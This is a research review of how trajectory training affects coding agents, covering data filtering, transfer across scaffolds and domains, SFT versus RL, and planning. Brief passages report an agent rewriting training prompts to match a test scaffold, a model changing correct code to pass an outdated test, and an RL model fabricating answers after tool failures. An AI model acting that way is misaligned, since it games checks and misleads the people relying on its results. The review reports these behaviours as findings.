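A failed trajectory usually contains valid tool calls and a sensible order of work. If a model learns as much from failures as from successes, it can't be learning mainly from correct final answers. Most training pipelines discard failures, according to *FailForge* (2026), but several projects have tested whether they should.

Shen and colleagues used no unit tests. They told a teacher model that a certain type of bug was near a randomly chosen function, whether or not there was one, and let it change the code. The teacher then wrote a description of the change and tried to reproduce the change from that description alone. They checked the second attempt by measuring the share of the original changed lines that reappeared in it. They trained Qwen3-32B on sets of up to 7,400 trajectories in which the second attempt had to reproduce all, three quarters, one quarter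 or none of those lines.

The resulting models' scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by less than three points. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.066), although three runs per condition may be too few to detect a small effect. Strict checking therefore isn't necessary at this scale. This doesn't mean that wrong solutions are as good as right ones, because an unchecked set still contains many good trajectories. Shen and colleagues expect checking to matter more once a model has learned what it can from unchecked examples.

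In command-line work, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 12.4% when Pi and colleagues trained it on all 264,207 trajectories for their synthetic tasks, and 5.1% when they used only the 83,448 successful ones. Having less data could explain some of the drop. But *Terminal-World* (2026) found that removing failures hurt performance more than using a smaller dataset, and that training the model to avoid the failures hurt it even more.

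*Terminal-Universe* (2026) suggests the opposite. Keeping only successful trajectories made little difference on one set of tasks (56.4 against 56.0) and helped slightly on a harder set (55.4 against 53.2), but both differences are within the noise.

Failed runs may be useful for training because they show an agent dealing with problems. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that keeping only successful runs can remove the failed installations and dead ends from which a model learns to diagnose problems. Other projects select trajectories by how the agent worked. In *ClawTrack* (2026), training on 5,000 trajectories with high process scores raised pass@3 by 10 to 19 points more, depending on the model, than training on 5,000 random successful ones. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), filtering by behavior gave an overall score of 30.7, compared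 with 26.1 for filtering by outcome.

AI agents that prepare training data now make similar choices. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), several removed trajectories with too many repeated commands, and one rewrote its training prompts to match the test scaffold.

An experiment by Shen and colleagues suggests that most of the gain comes from something other than format. They trained one model on 4,200 full trajectories and another on the same trajectories with the teacher's reasoning deleted, leaving only the tool calls. The first model resolved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified and the second resolved 23.0%, compared with 24.4% for the untrained model.

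The model gained nothing from the stripped trajectories, even though they still showed the correct syntax, the tool names and the order of the work. Shen and colleagues chose this starting model partly because it was already good at calling tools, so it had little format left to learn. The result comes from a single training run, and learning to act without reasoning may have hurt the model enough to hide a small gain from learning the format. Still, the 18-point difference came entirely from the reasoning text and is far larger than the usual variation between their runs.

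## Do the gains survive a change of scaffold?

In one text game, renaming the tools alone erased a model's gain from training. A new scaffold changes much more, including the prompt, the tools, the format of their output and how much of the history the model sees. In the best comparison available, roughly half to two thirds of the gain in software engineering survived a change of scaffold on average, but the results varied widely. One model gained more under one unfamiliar scaffold than under the scaffold it was trained on, but under another unfamiliar scaffold it scored lower than it had before fine-tuning.

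### Four models under four scaffolds

In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) built a program that intercepts each request a scaffold sends to its model and translates it for a different model. This lets an open model run inside Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, with no change to the scaffold. They tested open models this way on SWE-bench Verified, allowing 100 turns per issue.

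The comparison covered four scaffolds. Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source alternative to it, have a separate planning phase, which OpenHands lacks. mini-swe-agent has about 100 lines of code and no special format for tool calls, so the model writes commands directly.

The training trajectories also came from different scaffolds. *SWE-Lego* used OpenHands trajectories, and the cloud company Nebius reports doing the same in *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B*. Shen and colleagues trained SERA-32B on SWE-agent trajectories. *Nex-N1* (2025) describes training on trajectories from more than 200 automatically generated agent setups, in seven tool-call formats.

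The table gives the percentage of issues resolved. The gains over the starting model, in parentheses, are this report's calculations.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (starting model) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 (+23.6) | 44.2 (+21.0) | 8.4 (−10.0) | 37.6 (+29.6) |
| SERA-32B | 54.2 (+25.2) | 33.4 (+10.2) | 35.8 (+17.4) | 26.4 (+18.4) |
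| Nex-N1 | 50.5 (+21.5) | 50.8 (+27.6) | 26.2 (+7.8) | 15.6 (+7.6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (starting model) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 (+24.5) | 46.0 (+19.2) | 35.8 (+8.2) | 20.4 (+6.4) |

Trained models usually score lower outside OpenHands. Nebius's model fell 29.3 points, from 49.7% in OpenHands to 20.4% in mini-swe-agent. Its starting model also fell 11.2 points, so mini-swe-agent is a harder scaffold for both. The trained model still beat its starting model in 11 of the 12 comparisons outside OpenHands.

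### How much of the gain remains

The average gain was 23.7 points under OpenHands, 19.5 under Claude Code, 15.5 under mini-swe-agent and 5.9 under OpenCode. The 12 gains outside OpenHands average 13.6 points, which is 57% of the OpenHands average. Excluding the SWE-Lego model's result under OpenCode, where most of its tool calls failed, raises the share to 67%.

These percentages are rough because the trained models' scores in the OpenHands column come from their developers, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other three scaffolds. The SERA score isn't from OpenHands, since Ahmad and colleagues list the same 54.2% under SWE-agent. Shen and colleagues measured the SERA score with a 64,000-token context, twice the length they had trained on. The Nex-N1 developers allowed 150 turns instead of 100.

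The developers also measured lower scores for the starting model than the 29.0% in the table. *SWE-Lego* reports 23.2% for Qwen3-32B under OpenHands, and *Nex-N1* reports 12.9%. If we use each developer's own before-and-after scores, the average gain in the first column rises to about 29 points, and the share of that gain that remains under other scaffolds falls to between 47% and 54%.

Access to fixes in a project's later history can also distort the comparison. The SWE-Lego model scored 57.6% with that access, compared with the 52.6% in the table without it.

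Thangarajah and colleagues avoided most of these problems when they trained their own model under Claude Code. The model gained 10.0 points under Claude Code, 3.8 under mini-swe-agent and 1.6 under OpenCode. A much smaller share of the gain carried over to other scaffolds than in the main table, though the starting model already specialized in coding and the training set had only 576 trajectories.

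### Did training cause the gap?

Thangarajah and colleagues argue that training made the models more sensitive to the choice of scaffold, because the starting models' scores vary less from scaffold to scaffold. The gap between a starting model's best and worst scores is 21.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 13.6 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. For the trained models, the gap ranges from 27.8 to 44.2 points.

However, a model that resolves 29% of issues can't drop by 30 points. In relative terms, Qwen3-32B is very sensitive to the scaffold, keeping only 28% of its OpenHands score under mini-swe-agent. The three models trained from it keep 31%, 49% and 71%. In six of the 12 comparisons, the trained model kept a larger share of its score than its starting model did, and in the other six it kept a smaller share. Nebius's model fits the argument best, since it kept a smaller share than its starting model under all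 three scaffolds.

The table therefore shows that the effect of training depends heavily on the scaffold, ranging from a loss of 10.0 points to a gain of 29.6 for the same model. It doesn't show that training generally makes models more dependent on their scaffold. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to planning habits, but acknowledge that tool formats, turn management and context handling also differ between scaffolds. They did not test these separately.

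### When the scaffold can't read the model

The SWE-Lego model scored 8.4% under OpenCode because it wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode's parser could not read. Most of its trajectories contained no usable action.

The starting model had scored 18.4% under OpenCode, so training seems to have replaced a format that worked with one that didn't. The trained model could still fix bugs, since it resolved 37.6% of the issues under mini-swe-agent, which needs no such format.

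A translation program might solve this kind of problem without more training. Shen and colleagues wrote one so that people could use SERA in Claude Code. SERA learned to view and edit files with a single tool, while Claude Code has separate Read, Edit and Write tools, so the program converts between them. It also converts file paths, because every training trajectory used the same working directory. SERA still sometimes calls a `submit` tool that doesn't exist in Claude Code.

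Other trivial incompatibilities can be just as damaging. SERA-32B and Nex-N1 at first failed completely under Claude Code because of a context-length conflict, and Thangarajah and colleagues had to extend the models' context before testing them. When Nex-N1's developers compared models on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax-M2 scored 64.5% under Claude Code but 0% under OpenHands, because it kept looking for the code in `/workspace` instead of `/testbed`, the directory given in the instructions.

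A translation program can't fix every habit, though. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that rely on the order in which the training scaffold presents the history, and models that rely on the scaffold to tell them when to reflect or stop. Those models fail to plan for themselves under a scaffold that gives no such cues.

### Training under several scaffolds

The obvious remedy is to train on more than one scaffold. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes using trajectories from six scaffolds. When the Qwen team studied the scaffolds separately, more training data from one scaffold kept improving performance under that scaffold but transferred only weakly to others. Training on OpenHands trajectories helped little under SWE-agent, while training on SWE-agent trajectories worked moderately well under OpenHands.

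The team also varied the format of tool calls in the training data, using JSON, XML-like tags and Python-style calls among others. With the amount of data fixed, more formats led to higher scores on SWE-bench Verified. They then tested whether models could follow the tool formats of five coding environments. GLM-4.7 followed one format 100% of the time and another 0% of the time, while Qwen3-Coder-Next followed all five between 83% and 98% of the time.

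Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that mixing scaffolds in the training data isn't enough to make gains transfer. Nex-N1, which was trained on such a mix, did as well under Claude Code as under OpenHands, but gained less than 8 points under each of the other two scaffolds. The conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on one model, and there is no version of that model trained on a single scaffold for comparison.

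In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) compared RL training under one scaffold with training under 18, using the same training budget. They divided a scaffold into five parts: system prompt, tools, environment feedback, handling of past context and workflow. With three versions of each part, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible scaffolds. They chose the 18 so that every pairing of versions from two different parts appeared equally often. They then tested the trained models on 18 new combinations and on Claude Code.

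The tasks were general computer work, such as research, scheduling and handling files. The table shows the results with GRPO as averages over three benchmarks, calculated for this report.

| Model | Training | New combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 19.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | one scaffold | 31.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18 scaffolds | 40.9 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | none | 30.8 | 32.0 |
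| Qwen3-30B-A3B | one scaffold | 39.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 18 scaffolds | 44.4 | 41.2 |

Claude Code is a harder test than the new combinations, which contain only parts that the 18-scaffold models had already seen. Under Claude Code, training with one scaffold produced about a third of the gain from training with 18. With a second RL algorithm, training with 18 scaffolds again beat training with one for both models, by 2.5 and 6.3 points under Claude Code.

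Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, found almost no benefit in software engineering. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with SFT and then RL on recorded attempts from four scaffolds. They calculated the advantage in two ways, comparing each attempt either with others under the same scaffold or with attempts under all four. The second method provides a training signal on tasks the model always solves under OpenHands and never solves under another scaffold, but it may just reward whatever OpenHands makes easy.

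RL added 0.48 points with the first method and 0.77 with the second, averaged over the four training scaffolds. On a fifth scaffold not used in training, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13, both well within the noise. The choice of scaffold had a much larger effect, with average scores ranging from 2.1% under Aider to 9.3% under OpenHands.

This is weak evidence against training on several scaffolds. RL barely improved the model even on familiar scaffolds, so there was almost no gain to transfer. Le and colleagues also reused a fixed set of attempts at only 183 tasks, whereas Bai and colleagues had 13,500 tasks and collected new attempts as the model improved. Bai and colleagues' results are more convincing, but nobody has shown an equally large effect on bug fixing.

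*OpenForgeRL* (2026) also reports a benefit. A model trained only under a scaffold called ZeroClaw improved by 3.3 points under OpenClaw and 4.6 under Codex, two scaffolds it had not seen. Training under all three raised these gains to 9.5 and 20.3. Because the model had now trained under OpenClaw and Codex, the larger gains show that it helps to train on the scaffold people will use, not that training on a variety of scaffolds helps with new ones.

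The training method may matter as much as the number of scaffolds. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) compared SFT and RL on machine learning tasks, then tested the 30-billion-parameter models under an unfamiliar scaffold. The SFT model produced a valid submission in 17.7% of attempts, against 83.9% for the RL model, even though the RL model was trained on a single scaffold. This was the SFT models' worst result, but they were also brittle under other unfamiliar scaffolds.

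Developers now train on several scaffolds but disagree about which kind to use. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding 1.3 billion tokens of trajectories from outside scaffolds and keeping all their quirks, which improved generalization in internal tests. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) argues against using commercial scaffolds for RL because their safeguards, fixed workflows and extra instructions control too much of the model's behavior. Its developers built many small scaffolds instead. KAT-Coder's developers use both a minimal scaffold, for a clean training signal, and commercial ones, so that the model learns to cope when a scaffold cuts or rearranges its context.

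### What one score can support

If the answers did not leak, a score under one scaffold is good evidence that the model has the abilities the solved tasks require, but it does not reliably predict which model will do better under another scaffold. SERA-32B and the SWE-Lego model have nearly equal published scores, but SWE-Lego leads by 10.8 points under Claude Code and SERA leads by 27.4 under OpenCode. A low score under an unfamiliar scaffold is weak evidence of low ability until someone has checked that the scaffold could read the model's tool calls.

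Thangarajah and colleagues recommend reporting at least one score from a scaffold outside the training data. Some developers publish scores from several scaffolds. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes testing one model under several scaffolds with the same tasks and settings, and reports that its abilities transfer well. Qwen3-Coder-Next was trained on trajectories from SWE-agent, mini-swe-agent and OpenHands, and scores 70.6%, 71.1% and 71.3% under them on SWE-bench Verified. These close scores don't show how it would do under a new scaffold. Even under the three familiar ones, its score on SWE-bench Multilingual ranges from 56.2% to 64.3%.

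Measuring the effect of training also requires the starting model's score under every scaffold. Under mini-swe-agent, Qwen3-32B scored 8.0% and the SWE-Lego model scored 37.6%, a gain of 29.6 points. Without the starting model's score, the result would look like a 15-point loss from the change of scaffold.

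## Do the gains carry over to other kinds of task?

Agents keep much less of the gain when the task changes than when the scaffold changes. In one set of experiments, RL raised agents' scores by about 46 points in the environment they trained in and by about 3 points in others. Some models that learned to fix bugs became worse at closely related coding work. However, agents that practised only finding and annotating code, or rewriting single functions, became much better at fixing bugs, and training on office work raised one model's score in software engineering.

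### Bug-fixing models on other coding tasks

In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), a team led by researchers at the software company JetBrains, tested seven public models that other groups had trained to fix bugs as agents. They built three tests from the code of Django. Because 46% of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, these tests should show an improvement if bug-fixing practice makes a model better at working with code in general.

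The three tasks use 359 methods (functions that belong to a class). In method generation, the model gets a file with one method missing and a description of what it should do. In completion, it gets the first half of a method and writes the rest. In repair, it gets a file with one broken method and the error report from the failing tests, and returns a corrected version. Django's test suite grades the answers. Shibaev and colleagues also used LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles.

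The models had to answer in a single reply, without a scaffold. The table shows how each model's score differs from its starting model's, in percentage points.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
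| R2EGym-32B | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons outside SWE-bench and rose in the other 10. No score rose by more than 4.7 points, while 11 fell by at least 5 points. Six of the seven models got worse at repair, the test most like SWE-bench. OpenHands LM 32B's repair score fell from 47.4% to 13.9%.

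The results on method generation look better, with six models improving. But four of those six share a starting model, which was run only once. If that run scored low by chance, all four would seem to have improved. With 359 tasks, a single score near 60% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, by this report's calculation.

### Lost format or lost ability?

The trained models may have still been able to solve the problems but written their answers in a form suited to a scaffold. An error analysis in the paper's appendix partly supports this. Of the Django answers that went from right to wrong, 47.2% failed because of formatting or parsing errors, and the rest contained mistakes in the code. However, the main text reports that most of the models followed the required formats.

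Both statements can be true because two models account for most of the net loss on the three Django tests. In method generation, SWE-agent-LM-7B went from 190 correct answers to 21. The test program could no longer run 113 answers that had been correct before, often because the model had wrapped them in tags, and another 54 answers had faulty indentation. By this report's calculation, this model accounts for 63% of the net loss. OpenHands LM 32B, the only other model that Shibaev and colleagues describe as sometimes failing to follow instructions, accounts for another 24%. The other five models lost an average of 1.6 points per test. The 47.2% figure is therefore a poor guide to a typical model in the group, which followed the format and was about as good at these tasks as before.

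Agent trajectories may not be especially responsible for losses on other tasks, since narrow SFT of any kind seems to cause them. Shibaev and colleagues also trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models on each Django task separately, without any agent data. Every model improved by 5 to 23 points on the task it was trained on. On the other tests, five scores rose and 13 fell. The smaller model's score in method generation dropped from 52.9% to 19.8% after it was trained on completion.

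A more serious objection is that a single-reply test doesn't measure agency. These models learned from the trajectories to search a project, edit files and react to test results, and none of that helps when a model has one chance to write a method. Another experiment in the appendix supports this objection. Shibaev and colleagues gave some of the models the method-generation task inside the SWE-agent scaffold, with a limit of ten steps. The untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved 8.6% of the tasks, and SWE-agent-LM-32B solved 39.6%. At 7 billion parameters, the untrained model solved 0% and the trained model solved 24.5%.

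So the training carried over to a new task in the same scaffold. But the untrained larger model had solved 64.1% of these tasks without the scaffold, and the trained one needed 75 steps to reach 63.5% with it. It had learned to work through the scaffold without getting noticeably better at writing methods. This undermines claims that the training improves general coding ability, but it doesn't show whether learning one kind of long task makes an agent better at another.

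### Between coding tasks for agents

*Hybrid-Gym* (Xie, Liu et al., 2026) tests whether the gains carry over by giving the same agent different kinds of task. In SWT-Bench, the agent writes tests for a reported bug, and in Commit-0, it builds a software library. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B after training on different datasets.

| Training data | Fixing bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | Writing tests (SWT-Bench Verified) | Building libraries (Commit-0 Lite) |
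|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.0% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| SWE-Gym | 20.6% | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| SWE-smith | 40.2% | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| Hybrid-Gym | 32.4% | 16.9% | 13.5% |

Fine-tuning on SWE-Gym data nearly tripled the model's score at fixing bugs but cut its score at writing tests by more than two thirds. The larger and more varied SWE-smith data improved scores on all three kinds of task tested, though the gains outside bug fixing were small.

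A model fine-tuned on 4,470 Hybrid-Gym trajectories resolved 32.4% of SWE-bench Verified, although the data contain no bug fixing, test writing or library building. It also got stuck in loops in only 1.8% of its attempts, down from 29.4%. The trajectories come from four exercises. In the first, the agent finds a function from a short description and adds a comment to it. In the second, it finds the code responsible for a reported issue and leaves a comment with a plan for the fix. In the third, it marks everything a given function calls, and in the fourth, it rewrites a deleted function.

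The comparison with SWE-Gym isn't entirely fair, because Hybrid-Gym has nine times as many trajectories and used newer teachers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. With datasets of similar size but still different teachers, 500 function-finding trajectories raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 1.8% to 12.8% on SWE-bench Verified, while SWE-Gym's 491 trajectories raised it to 10.6%.

Xie and colleagues then varied the training tasks to see what transferred. When the agent wrote its plan in a message instead of in the file, most of the benefit for bug fixing disappeared, so the agent needed practice at editing. Programming puzzles that fit in one file didn't help much either, even inside a dummy project with the same tools. With the amount of data fixed, longer trajectories worked better than short ones, and drawing trajectories from more projects helped. Training on the 12 projects used in SWE-bench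 gave no extra benefit. Web agents, by contrast, did better on the sites they had trained on.

All this suggests that the model learned to find its way around a codebase and change it reliably. Bug fixing needs the same skills, so the transfer is real, but the tasks are closely related.

### Between domains

Average transfer is small when the domains have less in common. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used five environments, training two small Qwen2.5 models with RL in one environment at a time and testing them in all five. The environments were online shopping, answering questions with a search engine, text-based household chores, crafting in a Minecraft-like game, and a grid world.

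Each model's score rose by 15 to 79 points in the environment where it had trained. In the other four environments, the average change ranged from −3 to +7 points. By this report's calculation, the average gain was 46 points in the training environment and 3.4 elsewhere, or about 7% as much. Some individual scores changed much more than these averages. Training on search questions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1, while training in the grid world instead lowered it to 10.3.

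The gains carried over much better to harder tasks in the same environment. After training only on easy shopping tasks, the same model improved its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The models could evidently apply what they had learned to harder problems, as long as the available actions and the kind of information they received stayed the same.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that transfer between domains does not depend on how similar they look. Training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, helped agents more with text-based science experiments than training on household chores did. The environments that transferred best gave the agent more information to process and required more planning. Adding information to an environment was enough to improve transfer, but the link with planning is only a correlation.

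Some newer results with larger models are more encouraging. *Terminal-Universe* created about 10,300 training trajectories from software projects and tested a 27-billion-parameter model on command-line work. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 47.0% to 50.0%, with similar gains under two scaffolds. This gain is modest given that the two domains share most of their tools, and under one scaffold it is smaller than the spread in the starting model's results.

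The most surprising case comes from Surge AI, a company that sells training data. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 363 office tasks. The tasks involved documents, spreadsheets, web research and calendars, but no software engineering. The team started with SFT on 3,000 successful trajectories from Kimi K2.6, then applied RL with partial credit.

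| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| held-out office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| BFCL-V4 (function calling) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.5% | 26.3% |

On SWE-bench Pro, the trained model solved 77 tasks that the starting model had failed, but by this report's calculation it failed about 35 that the starting model had solved. The trained model ran formal tests in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5% for the starting model. The share of text it read more than once fell from 22.5% to 14.3%, and its code changes added an average of 112 lines, down from 416.

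In one task, the software had to keep certain line endings. The starting model wrote code that did this, then found an outdated test that expected the opposite and changed its code to pass it. The trained model kept to the original request. Ritchie and colleagues think that training on long office tasks teaches a model to keep track of its goals and check its work, whatever the subject.

That explanation fits the evidence, but it rests on one training run, which wasn't compared with an equal amount of software training. The starting score is also suspiciously low. Zhang and colleagues, using a different setup, measured 53.8% on the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro for a model from the same family with only 9 billion parameters. The larger model probably had a lot of ability that this setup didn't bring out, and the office training may have elicited some of it.

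Training on many domains at once avoids relying on transfer. In *Agent Data Protocol*, Song, Ramaneti and colleagues (2025) converted 13 datasets for coding, browsing and tool use into one format, giving 1.3 million trajectories. They report average gains of about 20% over the starting models, and better results than from training on individual datasets. The mixture also contains more data than each individual dataset, so quantity may explain part of its advantage. Xi and colleagues found that models could learn several environments one after another with little forgetting.

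### Does RL transfer better than SFT?

DeepSWE, which learned through RL on its own attempts, held up best of the seven models on the Django tests and LiveCodeBench. It improved on three of the four scores and lost only 0.9 points on the fourth. But it also started from a newer model than the rest, and one model isn't enough to show whether RL made the difference.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT and, separately, with RL to look up places in Beijing using 12 simple tools. For example, one tool turns a phone number into a name, and another turns the name into coordinates. The SFT model reached about 82% accuracy and the RL model 91%. They then changed the setting in ways neither model had seen. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model kept.

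| Change | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| a keyword in the tool-call format | 99% | 101% |
| the format of tool outputs | 100% | 99% |
| the rule for calculating a price | 84% to 93% | 101% |
| a tool that tells the agent to use another one | 59% to 79% | 97% to 99% |
| a new domain, medical registration | 72% | 96% |
| the order in which tools depend on each other | 48% | 48% |

Neither model had trouble with the surface changes. The RL model did much better when it had to read a new rule or follow an instruction in a tool's output, while the SFT model often carried on as if the tool had worked. Both did badly when the order was reversed so that a name led to a phone number. They kept trying the old order even though the tool descriptions gave the new one. The tie on this test may be a coincidence, since the SFT model had kept only 19% at an earlier point in training.

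The new medical domain is also similar to the original one. Each medical tool corresponds to an original tool, with the same inputs and outputs under different names. The RL model's 96% therefore shows that it could recognize a familiar problem in new words, which is much easier than moving from shopping to a grid world. Xi and colleagues' models were also trained with RL, and most of their gains were limited to one environment.

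Part of the SFT model's weakness came from its training data, which contained only successful runs in which nothing went wrong. When a necessary tool failed permanently, the model declined to answer 0.2% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the untrained model. The RL model usually detected the error but made up an answer anyway, probably because every task in its training had a solution. Lv and colleagues repeated the SFT with disturbances, such as failed tools and altered tool names, in 30% of the data. The new model declined to answer in 99.6% of cases where a necessary tool failed permanently, and it also performed much better under the other changes they retested.

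RL seems to transfer better when the task stays similar and the details change. But current recipes use SFT first, and *Paying Less Generalization Tax* reports that this stage makes a model generalize worse to domains that the SFT data left out, although it also protects the model from forgetting earlier knowledge during RL.

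## Do trained models plan better?

Trained models probably plan somewhat better, but nobody has separated better planning in software agents from the other things that trajectories teach. The most direct attempt raised a coding model's score by 10 points, but most of that gain disappeared when the model used scaffolds it hadn't trained with. The evidence on error recovery is clearer. Models get better at noticing their mistakes when they train on examples of mistakes and repairs, while ordinary successful trajectories help much less.

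### Two kinds of planning

Thangarajah and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit planning. Explicit planning means writing a plan before acting. For the guesthouse bug, the plan might be to find where the program counts nights, check what happens at New Year, correct the calculation and test it. Implicit planning is how an agent organizes its work as it goes: how it divides the job, when it stops reading and starts editing, which tool it uses next, and what it does after a failure.

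This definition of implicit planning is almost the same as that of scaffold conventions, which also concern the order and size of steps. An agent that runs the tests after every edit may have determined that the edit needed checking, or it may be repeating a routine from its training data. One way to tell is to check whether the order of its work changes with the task, which suggests planning, or with the scaffold, which suggests that it is responding to the scaffold.

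*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 9,374 attempts at SWE-bench Verified by 19 agents, built from 14 models and eight scaffolds. Agents that waited longer before their first edit resolved more issues (a correlation of 0.68). But an agent's timing barely depended on how large a fix the issue needed. On small and large fixes alike, an agent using Claude 3 Opus typically started editing at once, while OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet waited more than nine steps.

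The scaffold mattered less than the model. OpenHands gives the model 5,602 characters of instructions and SWE-agent gives it only 350, yet the same model did about as much checking under both (20.0 and 18.2 actions per attempt). So the order of work seems to depend mostly on the model, and little on the task or the scaffold. However, the size of the fix is a crude measure of what a task requires, because a one-line fix can take a lot of reading. The correlation also doesn't show that waiting helps, because stronger models may both read more and write better fixes.

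### How much a good plan is worth

Thangarajah and colleagues first measured how much a written plan helps, without any training. They ran Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open coding model, in Claude Code and changed only the source of the plan. The planner had up to 500 turns to study the code but could not edit it. The Qwen model then had 100 turns to fix the issue.

| Source of the plan | SWE-bench Verified |
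|---|---|
| no plan | 42.8% |
| the same model | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% or 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

The two scores for Opus depend on whether Claude Code could pass some of the planning work to other models.

A plan by Sonnet added 15 points, or 75 more issues. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute this entirely to the quality of the plan. But a planner that has read the code can also include the bug's location, and even the fix, in the plan. If the plan for the guesthouse includes replacing the subtraction on line 13 with a subtraction of dates, the hard part is already done. The 15 points therefore include the benefit of Sonnet's diagnosis.

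The same applies to the 5.4 points that the Qwen model gained with its own plan, since it also had up to 500 extra turns for reading. To isolate the plan's effect, one could let the model do the same exploration, then give it a note of what it found but no list of steps.

Sonnet's plans worked slightly better than those of Opus, the more capable model. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Opus may write plans that assume too much of a 30-billion-parameter model. That would fit the earlier finding that the strongest agent can be the worst teacher. But the difference is only 9 to 18 issues, so it may be noise.

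### Training on planning turns

In the second experiment, Thangarajah and colleagues tried to teach the Qwen model to plan. They had GLM-4.7, a larger open model, plan and then carry out repairs in Claude Code. They kept the successful trajectories, which covered 576 issues, and trained one copy of Qwen on the planning turns alone (14,162 examples) and another on planning and execution (36,259 examples). The last column is this report's calculation.

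| Training | No plan | Own plan | Benefit of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 42.8% | 48.2% | +5.4 |
| planning turns only | 53.8% | 53.2% | −0.6 |
| planning and execution | 52.8% | 55.8% | +3.0 |

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that both copies learned implicit planning, because both improved by at least 10 points without writing a plan. They conclude that the second also learned explicit planning, because it did even better when it wrote one.

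The first conclusion doesn't follow, because the planning turns contain much more than plans. There are about 25 planning turns per issue, by this report's calculation. The instructions limited the plan to eight steps, which fit in one turn, so most of the other turns must be searches and file reads in Claude Code's tool format. The model may have learned to use these tools, or to find bugs faster, without planning any better. The *Hybrid-Gym* experiments make this quite likely, since agents trained only to find and annotate functions also became much better at fixing bugs.

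The second conclusion is also doubtful. The untrained model gained more from writing a plan than either trained copy did, so training did not make the model better at using plans under Claude Code. A likely reason is that the planning phase makes a model study the code before editing, which the trained copies had already learned to do.

Thangarajah and colleagues acknowledge that their study lacks three controls. The first is a model trained only on execution turns. If it also gained 10 points, the planning turns would not be necessary for the gain. The second is a comparison with equal amounts of training text. The third is training on deliberately bad plans. If bad plans worked as well as good ones, the model would have learned something other than the plans' content.

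### The same model under other scaffolds

The third experiment tested the copy trained on planning and execution under OpenCode and mini-swe-agent, which it had not seen in training. Little of its gain without a plan carried over, as the cross-scaffold comparison showed. Thangarajah and colleagues emphasize larger gains of 13.0 points under Claude Code, 3.4 under OpenCode and 7.0 under mini-swe-agent. These figures compare the trained model with a plan to the untrained model without one, so they include the benefit that the untrained model also gets from planning. The table compares the two models either both with a plan or both without one, and the gains with a plan are this report's calculations.

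| Scaffold | No plan, before → after | Own plan, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.8% → 52.8% (+10.0) | 48.2% → 55.8% (+7.6) |
| OpenCode | 46.0% → 47.6% (+1.6) | 47.4% → 49.4% (+2.0) |
| mini-swe-agent | 35.4% → 39.2% (+3.8) | 37.2% → 42.4% (+5.2) |

The 2.0-point gain under OpenCode is ten issues out of 500, which could easily be chance. The 5.2-point gain under mini-swe-agent is more convincing.

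Thangarajah and colleagues argue that the model learned a general planning skill, which helps most under scaffolds that resemble Claude Code. But the model gained less under OpenCode, which has a separate planning phase like Claude Code's, than under mini-swe-agent, which has none. The untrained model had also done better under OpenCode than under Claude Code. A simpler explanation is that the untrained model had some trouble specific to Claude Code, which training mostly fixed.

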